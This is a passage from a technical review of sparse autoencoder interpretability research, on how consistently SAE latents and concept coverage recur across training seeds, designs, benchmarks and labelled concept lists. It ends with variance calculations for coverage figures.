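The studies also used different language models. The results in favour of L1 all come from GPT-2, including the two earlier studies with more than 90% overlap, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. Even within their experiments, the rankings changed between models. JumpReLU was second to last on Pythia but roughly level with BatchTopK on Gemma. The Gated design, which also relies on an L1 penalty, was not far behind TopK on either model, so the penalty itself cannot be the reason the ordinary L1 SAEs disagreed.

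L1 dictionaries with few dead latents probably agree better across runs than TopK ones, but with worse reconstruction or sparsity. Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off between reconstruction and agreement across the designs they studied. The GPT-2 comparison does show one, both within TopK as k varies and between TopK and L1. Since the ranking is unsettled, a team that needs a reproducible dictionary would do better to train its own design twice and compare the runs than to rely on the published ranking.

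### Starting weights, data order and data sample

Nearly all of these percentages come from runs that differ only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose used the same text in the same order for every run. Gerasimov and colleagues drew activations at random from a buffer but repeated the same draws in every run. The Pythia 70M runs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also shared their data order, which the paper acknowledges probably makes latents easier to match. Song and colleagues describe their runs as differing only in initialization.

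Changing only the order of the data, with the same starting weights, would measure how much the order adds to the variation between runs. Changing both would better reflect practice.

The Gemma Scope SAEs share a starting seed, which is a problem for at least one published result. Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to align these SAEs' latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and reported good matches. Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depend on the shared seed. Repeating the alignment with SAEs trained from different seeds would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

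There is less evidence on the effect of changing the data sample. In Peng and colleagues' embedding SAEs, fewer latents generally matched between SAEs trained on different text collections than between SAEs trained with different seeds, although the settings were not identical.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that only one dictionary is best for the data, up to reordering, and that training finds it. The persistent disagreement between seeds on identical data suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for TopK SAEs at current sizes.

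They also compared random sampling of activations with picking points far apart, to cover more of the activation space, at the same budget. Random samples gave better reconstructions, but the spread-out samples gave latents with better automatic descriptions in 79% of the comparisons. The comparison measured quality rather than how well the latents matched, but the results make it likely that two teams with different sampling methods would learn partly different latents even from the same text.

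## Which latents recur and what they do

If two GPT-2 dictionaries share about three quarters of their latents, the effect on a coverage check depends on what the other quarter represents. A search for chemical elements or kinds of deception would miss little if those latents represent fragments of words, but more if they represent rare substances.

### Firing frequency

Gerasimov and colleagues found in 96 runs on GPT-2 that stable latents, which appear in nearly every run, fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Stable latents are also more likely to fire very strongly. Multiplying the firing rates by the size of each group gives about 38 stable and 3 unstable latents among the 64 active on an average token, with the other 23 or so in the intermediate group.

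Song and colleagues sorted the latents of a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M by how often they fired and compared them with their partners in a second run:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with partner | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
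| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

This fits the theory of atomic features, which guarantees recovery only for sufficiently common concepts. But the spread within each group is wide. The second-rarest group has an average of 0.742 and a standard deviation of 0.295, so it must contain some latents with near-perfect partners and others with very poor ones.

Paulo and Belrose found a less orderly pattern in the MLP outputs of the same model. They took one of their nine SAEs, counted how often each latent fired over 10 million tokens, and checked how many of the other eight SAEs had a counterpart. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight, and the least frequent had none. Between these extremes, similarity tended to rise as frequency fell, and many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents with counterparts in all eight.

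Frequency is therefore a poor guide to whether an individual latent will recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measures this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Frequency alone has an AUROC of about 0.61 on Pythia 70M, 0.57 on Pythia 160M and 0.49 on GPT-2.

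These scores leave out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' table, similarity falls most steeply below roughly that rate, so rarity probably matters mainly among the rarest latents. Leaving them out may also explain why frequency is useless as a predictor on GPT-2, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found a clear difference between the averages there. A few very frequent latents can also raise an average without changing how typical latents rank.

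A list of concepts is likely to include some rare ones. If a xenon latent fired twice per million tokens, it would belong to the rarest group in the table, where the average cosine is 0.514. That group has only 127 of about 16,000 latents, which suggests that a dictionary of this size has latents for few such concepts.

### Explanations of stable and unstable latents

To find out what the latents represent, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write a short explanation of each one from 15 pieces of text. The model then used the explanation to predict whether the latent would fire on each of 14 new pieces. The detection score is the share of correct predictions. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

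The explanations also differ in kind. Typical unstable latents respond to the letters "Tor" at the start of a word or to words beginning with "ve", while typical stable ones respond to the phrase "so as to" or to reflexive pronouns. Among explanations with a detection score above 0.7, certain keywords are much more common in one group than in the other:

| Keyword | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
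|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Stable and unstable latents show a similar difference when grouped by how many different tokens they fire on. Among latents that fire on few different tokens, the unstable ones respond to punctuation and formatting, and the stable ones to single words and close synonyms. Among latents that fire on many, the unstable ones respond to short pieces of words, and the stable ones to broader concepts with many wordings.

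The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, shown 100 labelled explanations and nothing else about the latents, sorted 100 new ones into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy. That test used equal numbers of each kind, but in the full dictionary stable latents outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If GPT-5 had the same error rate for both kinds, roughly four in ten of the latents it called unstable in the full dictionary would be stable.

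The keywords are also an unreliable guide to whether an individual latent is stable. About 740 explanations in the stable group contain "substring", compared with about 400 in the unstable group, because the stable group is much larger. Roughly two thirds of unstable latents have an explanation that scores above 0.7, compared with about three quarters of stable ones, so unstable latents are often meaningful too.

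This is mildly reassuring for many lists of concepts, because few people want to know whether a dictionary has a latent for words starting with "Tor". But some lists consist of surface forms, such as Chanin and colleagues' 26 first-letter concepts, and results on such lists may depend more on the seed than results on a list of topics would.

Paulo and Belrose scored explanations for all the latents in two of their SAEs. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the scores were above 0.8. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a sizeable fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague explanation about characters embedded in longer words,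 which scored 0.56. Another latent, for definite articles and other common words in formal legal language, scored 0.91, but its cosine similarity with its closest match was only 0.27.

The first dictionary covers country names in legal citations, but the second may well have nothing comparable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run can miss interpretable latents. But they chose the pairs for this contrast, so the examples do not show how often runs miss such latents.

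Poorly matched latents usually have unrelated explanations. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

### Explanations from untrained models

A good explanation is weak evidence that a latent matters to the model, because latents from SAEs trained on a network with randomised weights can get good explanations too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, explanation scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for the trained models.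 The researchers recommend routinely using randomised models as baselines.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a random GPT-2, explanations could also score well, and only the loss of stable latents showed that the model was untrained. The explanations probably scored well because a random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find latents for particular words and word fragments even if the network has learned nothing about them.

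This weakens the case for the country-name latent, since its score of 0.865 might reflect a regularity in legal text that the model never uses. The control is inconclusive, though, because it compares whole dictionaries and because a latent that fails to recur in a trained model may still represent something the model learned.

### Shared subspaces

When a latent has no match, the second dictionary may lack its direction entirely, or it may describe the same region of activation space along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation often applies. They collected the decoder vectors of the unstable latents in each run and measured how many dimensions they occupy with the effective rank:

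effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the set of vectors, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Singular values measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. If it extends equally along m axes and not at all along the others, its effective rank is m. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and stable latents had 80% to 81%.

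They then took the main axes of the unstable latents in one run and found that these captured nearly as much of the other runs' unstable latents as each run's own axes did. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run, and it worked almost equally well on other runs. Its F1 levelled off at about 0.7, while calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 or less.

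Unstable latents in different runs do come from a similar part of activation space. But "low-rank" here means about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with two dimensions in the artificial data. Two subspaces of that size overlap heavily even when their directions are random, since a random vector has about 65% of its squared length in any 500 of the 768 dimensions. This makes the overlap between runs less striking.

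*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a pattern. In a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint, all the best solutions for a given dataset project the activations onto the same subspace, and the training procedure determines which axes describe it. An SAE has less freedom, since it stays exactly equivalent only when its latents are reordered or rescaled. But latents that are often active together may still be able to exchange axes with little effect on the loss. The paper therefore expects starting weights and regularisation to affect SAEs' agreement on individual directions more than their agreement on subspaces, though it proves this only for the linear case.

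In Li's ablation experiments, even a fitted weighted sum of all the latents in a second SAE hardly ever reproduced the effect of a poorly matched latent in the first. This result is compatible with the subspace account, because the weights in the sum were fixed and two sets of axes may need a different combination for each input. A check for one latent, or for a fixed combination of latents, can therefore fail even if both dictionaries span the same region.

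### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs to identify the stable latents is expensive, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a single run contains enough information. For each latent in the Pythia 70M dictionaries with k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens, a simple classifier receives six statistics:

- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary
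- reconstruction contribution, the increase in reconstruction error when the latent is switched off, averaged over the tokens where it fires
- mean activation, its average strength when it fires
- the length of its encoder vector
- how often it fires
- its encoder bias, the constant offset that makes it easier or harder to activate

The classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. The contributions of the statistics are uneven:

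| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Encoder length | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |

Frequency doesn't improve the prediction once the other five predictors are available. Crowding is the best single predictor, and latents with close neighbours recur more often than isolated ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected every run to find an isolated direction, but thought that different runs might find different sets of axes in a crowded region.

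A latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so the researchers compared when the latents fire. Stable latents and their best matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The researchers also rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps the distances between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance.

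These checks make it unlikely that crowded latents recur only because any direction in a shared subspace would count as a match. They do not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account, which concerns the latents that fail to match. Both findings can hold if unstable latents are spread thinly over their shared region, because vectors can occupy fewer dimensions without having close neighbours. It is still unclear why crowded latents recur, but the researchers suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that attract latents in every run, while isolated latents are often accidents of the starting weights.

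The predictor transfers well between models of the same family. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On the larger Pythia 410M, whose SAEs had half the training, the corresponding scores were 0.819 and 0.831.

The classifier trained on Pythia scored 0.414 on GPT-2, worse than chance, when its input statistics were scaled by their Pythia averages and spreads. The main cause is the reconstruction contribution, which varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 and so dominated the other statistics. Rescaling each statistic to its range in GPT-2, which needs no stability labels, raised the score to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. Transfer between training lengths was weaker. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on SAEs trained for 1 billion.

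The scores also depend on which latents the test includes. It excludes latents that match in only one of the two other runs, so it covers only the clearer cases. It also excludes rarely firing latents, which are the most likely to represent the rare items on a concept list. The predictor is untested on SAE designs other than TopK.

When checking coverage, such a predictor can help judge whether a latent found in one run would appear in another, but not whether a concept with no latent in that run would gain one, because its statistics are computed from existing latents.

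### Whether unstable latents are dispensable

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much each kind of latent contributes to the reconstruction. They switched off N randomly chosen stable latents and measured the explained variance of the resulting reconstruction. They then did the same with 4N unstable latents, because these fire less often, and repeated both tests with ten random draws for each N. They also fed the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

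On both measures, removing 4N unstable latents had a small effect and removing N stable ones had a much larger one, even though, at the average firing rates, the 4N unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as the N stable ones.

Li found a similar result in vision models using a different method. In two of the three settings, Li selected the latents in each SAE that passed the ablation test with their matches in all four other SAEs. In nine of the ten SAEs, these latents reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size.

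A dictionary without its unstable latents reconstructs ordinary text almost as well. But an average over all tokens barely changes when a rare concept is lost, even one that matters a great deal, such as bioweapons to someone checking what a model knows about them. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and switching it off completely destroys the reconstruction of those tokens. If the tokens are otherwise typical, the explained variance of the whole text falls by less than 0.001 percentage points.

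The random draws could also let a few influential latents go unnoticed among many that do little. A better test would switch off a latent only on texts that contain its concept and measure the damage there. Some evidence also suggests that less stable directions are useful. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents that had all recurred fairly often across runs, then trained it a little further. Some of its latents moved to directions that recur less often, apparently because these improved reconstruction.

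The masking test also leaves out the 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable. Based on the GPT-2 figures, these make up at least half of the latents found in one run but not another. The keyword counts suggest that they are less tied to surface forms than the unstable latents are. Among latents that reappear 5% to 10% of the time, the share of explanations containing "substring" drops to 21%, and the share containing "phrase" rises to 21%. Many latents that appear in some runs but not others may therefore represent the kinds of concepts people put on lists.

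Two SAEs can cover the same concept without having matching latents. In the physics networks of *PhysSAE*, only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7 in a run with another seed, yet some latents closely tracked physical quantities, with a correlation of up to 0.95. *PhysSAE* argues that the effects of such latents are stable even though the dictionaries are not, but it bases this on separately trained physics networks, not on several SAEs trained on one network. For SAEs trained on the same model, labelled examples can show whether they detect the same concept when their latents don't match.

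## Checks against lists of labelled concepts

A researcher can also start from a list of concepts and look for a latent for each one. In the best-known study of this kind, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

### Frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

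For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on its last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote explanations of the five most active latents, and a human rater judged whether any explanation gave the concept as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

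Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of the four categories that a single word names with little ambiguity and that vary widely in frequency. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for the word in text similar to the SAEs' training data, which also counts other meanings of words such as "lead". Common elements nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

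The cut-off also followed a simple rule. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

1 ÷ (number of working latents)

The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, and its cut-off was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The smallest dictionary's cut-off was a little under one in a million. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of working latents, the three curves nearly merged into a single S-shape. By this rule, a dictionary must have around a billion working latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

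They speculate that this may reflect Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n times as common as the most common one. If a dictionary's W working latents represented the W most common concepts, the rarest concept covered would have a frequency proportional to 1/W. But that would produce a sharp cut-off, and the observed one is gradual.

The seed could matter in the gradual part of the curve. Templeton and colleagues had one dictionary at each width, so the 50% is the share of concepts found in one run and may not be any concept's chance of being found across runs. Suppose that 40 concepts lie at the cut-off and a dictionary has latents for 20 of them. If each concept has an even chance in every run, a second run will also find about 20, but the two runs will disagree on about half of the 40. If the outcome depends on something fixed, such as how much the model uses each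 concept, the second run will find the same 20, but the curve will be the same in both cases.

The reconstruction can also contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

### Birds and everyday objects

For images, researchers have since replaced the rater's judgement with labels people had already given each picture. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the vectors that two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, produce for whole images. For each labelled concept, they found the latent whose firing had the highest F1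 score against the labels.

They also allowed a concept to use several latents. Their procedure picks the latent that agrees best with the labels, removes the images on which it fires, and looks for another latent that fits the remaining images. A group counts as active if any of its latents fires, and the procedure stops when adding a latent no longer improves the group's F1. Groups of up to three latents consistently had higher F1 than single latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents for each bird attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer.

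An "any member fires" rule works when punctuation has split into commas, full stops and question marks. It fails for a concept that combines "large non-capital city" with "in New York State", because both latents must fire at once. The same is true of the example Klotz and colleagues use to illustrate their method, a striped belly that has split into a latent for stripes and one for bellies. Zhang and colleagues' groups, in which every latent must be active, would suit that example better.

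Wide dictionaries also score well by chance, because more latents mean more candidates for the best match, even in an SAE with random weights. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, among SAEs trained on CLIP's bird vectors, BatchTopK did best at 512 latents, Matryoshka at 256 and TopK at 2,048. On the everyday objects, scores mostly kept improving or levelled off as dictionaries grew. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the vision model did represent some of the concepts the SAEs missed.

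The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain or a spotted breast. They checked whether the latents matched to that concept switched on or off as they should. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the labels improved with width, but the response to the edits peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. Some of the apparent gain in coverage from a wider dictionary can therefore come from latents that follow something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

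This is a careful test of a fixed concept list, but it mainly compares widths, SAE designs and matching rules, and its headline score is F1 averaged over all concepts. Neither the comparisons nor the score shows whether the same bird attributes would have latents after retraining.

### Coverage by combinations of latents

Under a looser definition, a dictionary covers a concept if it can build the concept's direction from several decoder vectors. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) take their reference directions from concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict concepts labelled by people and then base their decision on those predictions, so training gives each labelled concept its own direction.

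The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all weighted sums of its decoder vectors with no negative weights. If vᵢ is the direction of labelled concept i and D₁, D₂, … are the decoder vectors, Rocchi and colleagues look for weights αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 such that

vᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼDⱼ

and they expect a good dictionary to need only a few non-zero weights. Coverage is one of five measures in their framework, alongside the sparsity of the combination, two measures of alignment (one for directions and one for activations) and how well a regression predicts the concepts. They argue that none of the five is enough by itself.

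Coverage needs the sparsity measure because a random dictionary would "cover" any list of concepts if there were no limit on how many latents could be combined. The three latents in the hue example already reach every direction in their plane. In 768 dimensions, nonnegative combinations of 16,384 random vectors almost certainly reach every direction.

Changing the random seed probably affects this kind of coverage less than it affects a search for single latents. Rotating the three hue latents can leave none centred on red, but a combination of two of them can still give the red direction. In Rocchi and colleagues' benchmarks, agreement with the labelled concepts was best at intermediate sparsity.

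Like a decoder match, this kind of coverage does not show when the latents fire. A dictionary could contain the right decoder vectors for "deception" but have no group of latents that becomes active on deceptive text, and someone monitoring a model needs such a group.

### Repeated evaluation and repeated training

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders trained on language models, and some of its tests start from labelled concepts. In single-latent probing, for instance, the software takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, picks the most informative latent and trains a small classifier on that latent alone. High accuracy means one latent comes close to detecting the concept.

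Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary by chance. In one test, Chanin evaluated a trained SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, five times with a different random seed for each evaluation. Single-latent probing accuracy averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009, or 1.2% of the average. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the gap to be reliable.

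Those repeats don't measure the effect of retraining, because the latents were the same every time. Another part of the audit covered four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed in one setting and were each trained from three seeds. Chanin scored every SAE at nine points during training and split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between training seeds, and between points in the same run. The table also lists the variation from the repeated evaluations of the fixed SAE.

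| Test | Variation on repeated evaluation | Share from variant | Share from training seed | Share from point in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, 5 datasets | 1.2% | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| Five latents, 5 datasets | 0.3% | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| One latent, 113 datasets | 0.2% | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Five latents, 113 datasets | 0.2% | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Automatic explanations | 0.5% | 16% | 11% | 72% |

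For single-latent probing on five datasets, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation. Each seed's score is an average over nine points in training, so evaluation noise adds only about 3 percentage points to that share if it is independent between points. The share does not measure the size of the seed effect. The four variants were very similar, so even a small effect could account for most of the variation between them.

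The test with 113 datasets looks much less dependent on the seed, probably because the concepts a run detects well offset those it detects badly. It also uses a more careful method for fitting its classifiers. A stable average makes it a better benchmark, but the average could be stable even if different concepts did well each time.

On nine of the audit's 34 scores, the best of the four variants was different for each of the three training seeds. Chanin acknowledges that chance could produce this result. If the best variant for each seed were random, all three would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. On another nine scores, the same variant was best for all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance, although several of these scores measure nearly the same thing.

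As Chanin notes, three seeds is a small sample. Each SAE was also trained on only 300 million tokens, so longer training might reduce the variation between seeds.

In a reduced version of the audit's five-latent test, an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity had an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained one. A threshold of 70% accuracy would therefore count concepts as covered by latents that had learned nothing. Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder vectors barely changed its accuracy (0.857), because probing uses only the latents' activations. Two dictionaries could therefore score the same on a concept list while failing every comparison of decoder vectors.

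Chanin also checked probing results against the known features in artificial data, using 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and 16,384 planted features. When a concept was a single feature among the 4,096 most common, SAEs with better single-latent accuracy tended to recover the planted directions better (rank correlation 0.70). The correlation fell to 0.48 when a concept combined several features, as "the letter L" combines capital and lower-case forms. It was about zero, as expected, for features so rare that the SAEs had no room for them.

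### Groups of words that recur across seeds

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking whether retrained SAEs recover the same content. They trained SAEs on the rows of a language model's unembedding matrix instead of its activations. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and turns the model's final state into a score for each possible next token. For Qwen3.5-2B, they trained three SAEs at each of two widths, using different seeds that changed the starting weights, data order and sampling.

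One study uses a list of 63 contrasts between two words, such as "bug" and "insect". For each word, it takes the latents that most favour that word over the other and groups the tokens most strongly associated with those latents. It then measures what share of the tokens found by two runs the third run also finds. This share was 74.9% at the larger width and 72.0% at the smaller. Choosing each word's nearest neighbours in the matrix, without any SAE, recovered 43% to 49%, and groups from unrelated contrasts recovered under 2%.

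The 0.749 and 0.720 figures cover only tokens that had already appeared in two runs, which favours the tokens most likely to appear again. For whole groups, the number of tokens shared by two runs divided by the number found in either averaged just 0.214 and 0.240. If the groups are similar in size, about 35% to 39% of one run's tokens appear in another run's group. Some tokens therefore recur much more reliably than others, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for latents.

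The decoder vectors agreed even less. At the larger width, matched latents had an average cosine of 0.31 to 0.34, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. But He and colleagues found that groups of up to three latents from another run typically recovered 83% to 90% of a latent's top 12 tokens, compared with 25% for random groups. Much of the content came back after retraining, but it was spread differently across latents. A coverage check that requires a single latent to match a concept would therefore change more between runs than one that accepts a small group.

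Changing the training recipe also had a large effect. The researchers' earlier dictionary, trained with different preprocessing, recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer runs agreed on.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary SAEs, because they train on activations from billions of tokens in context, while the unembedding matrix has only one fixed example per token. The study also measures which words a dictionary groups together, not whether a latent detects a concept in text.

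### A seed-by-seed coverage experiment

No published study appears to report, seed by seed, which concepts on a fixed list have a latent in SAEs trained on a real model. Zhang and colleagues' ten-seed test used artificial data. The experiment itself is simple: train many SAEs that differ only in their seed, check each against the same list with the same criterion, and publish the full table of results. Here is a made-up example with four concepts and four runs:

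| Concept | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tin | yes | no | yes | no |
| Argon | no | yes | no | yes |
| Xenon | no | no | no | no |

Coverage is 50% in every run, but the concepts covered vary with the seed. Tin and argon are each covered in some runs and not in others, which a comparison of the totals would not show.

The list would have to suit the width of the dictionary. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for small dictionaries, the cut-off for one with 16,384 latents is about 60 occurrences per million tokens. Many chemical elements are much rarer than that and would be missing from every run, so they couldn't show how coverage differs between seeds. The list should cover concepts with frequencies from about a tenth of the cut-off to ten times it, mostly near the cut-off. Linear probes could first confirm that the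 model represents each concept.

A researcher who picks the best of 16,384 latents and scores it on the same examples will overstate how good it is, so the latent should be chosen on one set of labelled texts and scored on another. Running the same test on untrained SAEs of equal width and sparsity would show how often a concept passes by chance. A latent that scores near the threshold may also pass or fail depending on which texts the researcher uses. Scoring every SAE on several samples of labelled text would separate this variation from real differences between runs, much as Chanin separated evaluation noise from training noise.

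Each concept that fails could then be tested against groups of up to three latents, first counting a group as active when any of its latents fires, then only when all of them do. If a concept passes only this second test, the dictionary has split it across latents or represents it through a combination of them, so calling it absent would be misleading.

With ten runs, the standard error of a single concept's chance of detection can be as large as 16 percentage points, so the results would be more reliable for groups of concepts of similar frequency. The runs would show whether the gradual part of the Claude curve comes from luck or from fixed differences between concepts. Most concepts near the cut-off would appear in only some runs if the cause is luck, while nearly all would appear in every run or in none if the cause is fixed differences.

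The same table would show whether a latent's reappearance probability predicts coverage well. For each concept that one run covers, the researcher could check whether the covering latent has a match in the next run and, separately, whether the next run covers the concept. A second set of runs that varied the text sample as well as the starting weights would better reflect what happens when two teams build their own dictionaries.

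Some of these checks need no new training. Gerasimov and colleagues have already trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differ only in their seed, so they would need only the labelled texts. Chanin has published the Matryoshka SAEs from the audit, with three seeds for each variant. Anyone could run the single-latent test on them and report each of the 113 datasets separately. Three seeds are too few to estimate the chance that a run covers any one concept, but they would show how often the runs disagree.

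## Calculating how chance affects a coverage figure

Without such an experiment, we can still calculate how much coverage would vary between runs under stated assumptions. The examples below use invented probabilities, not measurements of any SAE.

### A probability for each concept

Suppose a list has L concepts, and a single training run has probability pᵢ of producing a latent that meets the criterion for concept i. This probability depends on both the training recipe, which is everything held fixed across runs (such as the model, layer, width and sparsity), and what varies. If a concept such as xenon is rare, its probability may depend on whether runs differ only in their starting weights or also in their sample of text. The probability pᵢ differs from a latent's reappearance probability because any latent that meets the criterion covers the concept.

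Over many runs, the average coverage is

expected coverage = (1/L) Σᵢ pᵢ

If the concepts are independent, so that finding one tells us nothing about whether the run found another, the variance is

variance of coverage = (1/L²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Concepts that every run finds, or that no run finds, add nothing to this sum. A concept with an even chance adds the most.

The same probabilities determine how often two runs disagree about individual concepts. The chance that exactly one of them finds concept i is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

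expected number of disagreements = 2 Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If a run finds concept i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs disagree on Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) concepts on average, even if the concepts are correlated. When the concepts are independent, this is twice the variance of the number of concepts a run finds.

### A list of 100 concepts

Suppose every run finds 60 of 100 concepts, no run finds another 20, and each run finds each of the remaining 20 with probability 0.5. Expected coverage is 60 + 10 = 70%. If the 20 uncertain concepts are independent, the variance of the number found is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so coverage has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Two runs disagree on 10 concepts on average. If one run had 69% coverage and the next had 71%, they would probably disagree on about half of the uncertain concepts, but someone who saw only the coverage figures might conclude that the seed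 hardly matters.

Correlation changes the spread of the total but not the average number of disagreements. If each pair of uncertain concepts has correlation ρ, the variance of the number found is 5(1 + 19ρ):

| Behaviour of the 20 uncertain concepts | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Average disagreements between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| every run finds exactly ten, chosen at random | 70% | 0 points | 10 |
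| independent | 70% | 2.2 points | 10 |
| correlation of 0.1 between each pair | 70% | 3.8 points | 10 |
| each run finds all or none | 70% | 10 points | 10 |

In the last case, coverage is either 60% or 80%, and two runs disagree on 20 concepts or on none.

In a real dictionary, the correlation between concepts could be positive or negative. The fixed number of latents makes concepts slightly less likely to appear together, though with thousands of latents and 100 concepts the effect is probably small. A run could also miss many concepts at once if many of its latents die or, when the concepts are chemical elements, if the text sample contains little chemistry.

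People often use a different error bar for a percentage, √(c(1 − c) ÷ L), where c is the coverage. For 70% of 100 concepts it gives 4.6 points, about twice the independent figure above. This formula assumes that every concept has the same 70% chance of being covered. It also measures how much coverage would vary with a new list of similar concepts, rather than with a new seed.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of the 32 London boroughs in a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. If each borough gets a latent independently of the others, the standard deviation of this percentage between training runs could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 9 points. It would be 0 if the same boroughs got latents every time, and nearly 9 if every borough had a 60% chance of getting one.

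### Finding a rare concept, and not finding it

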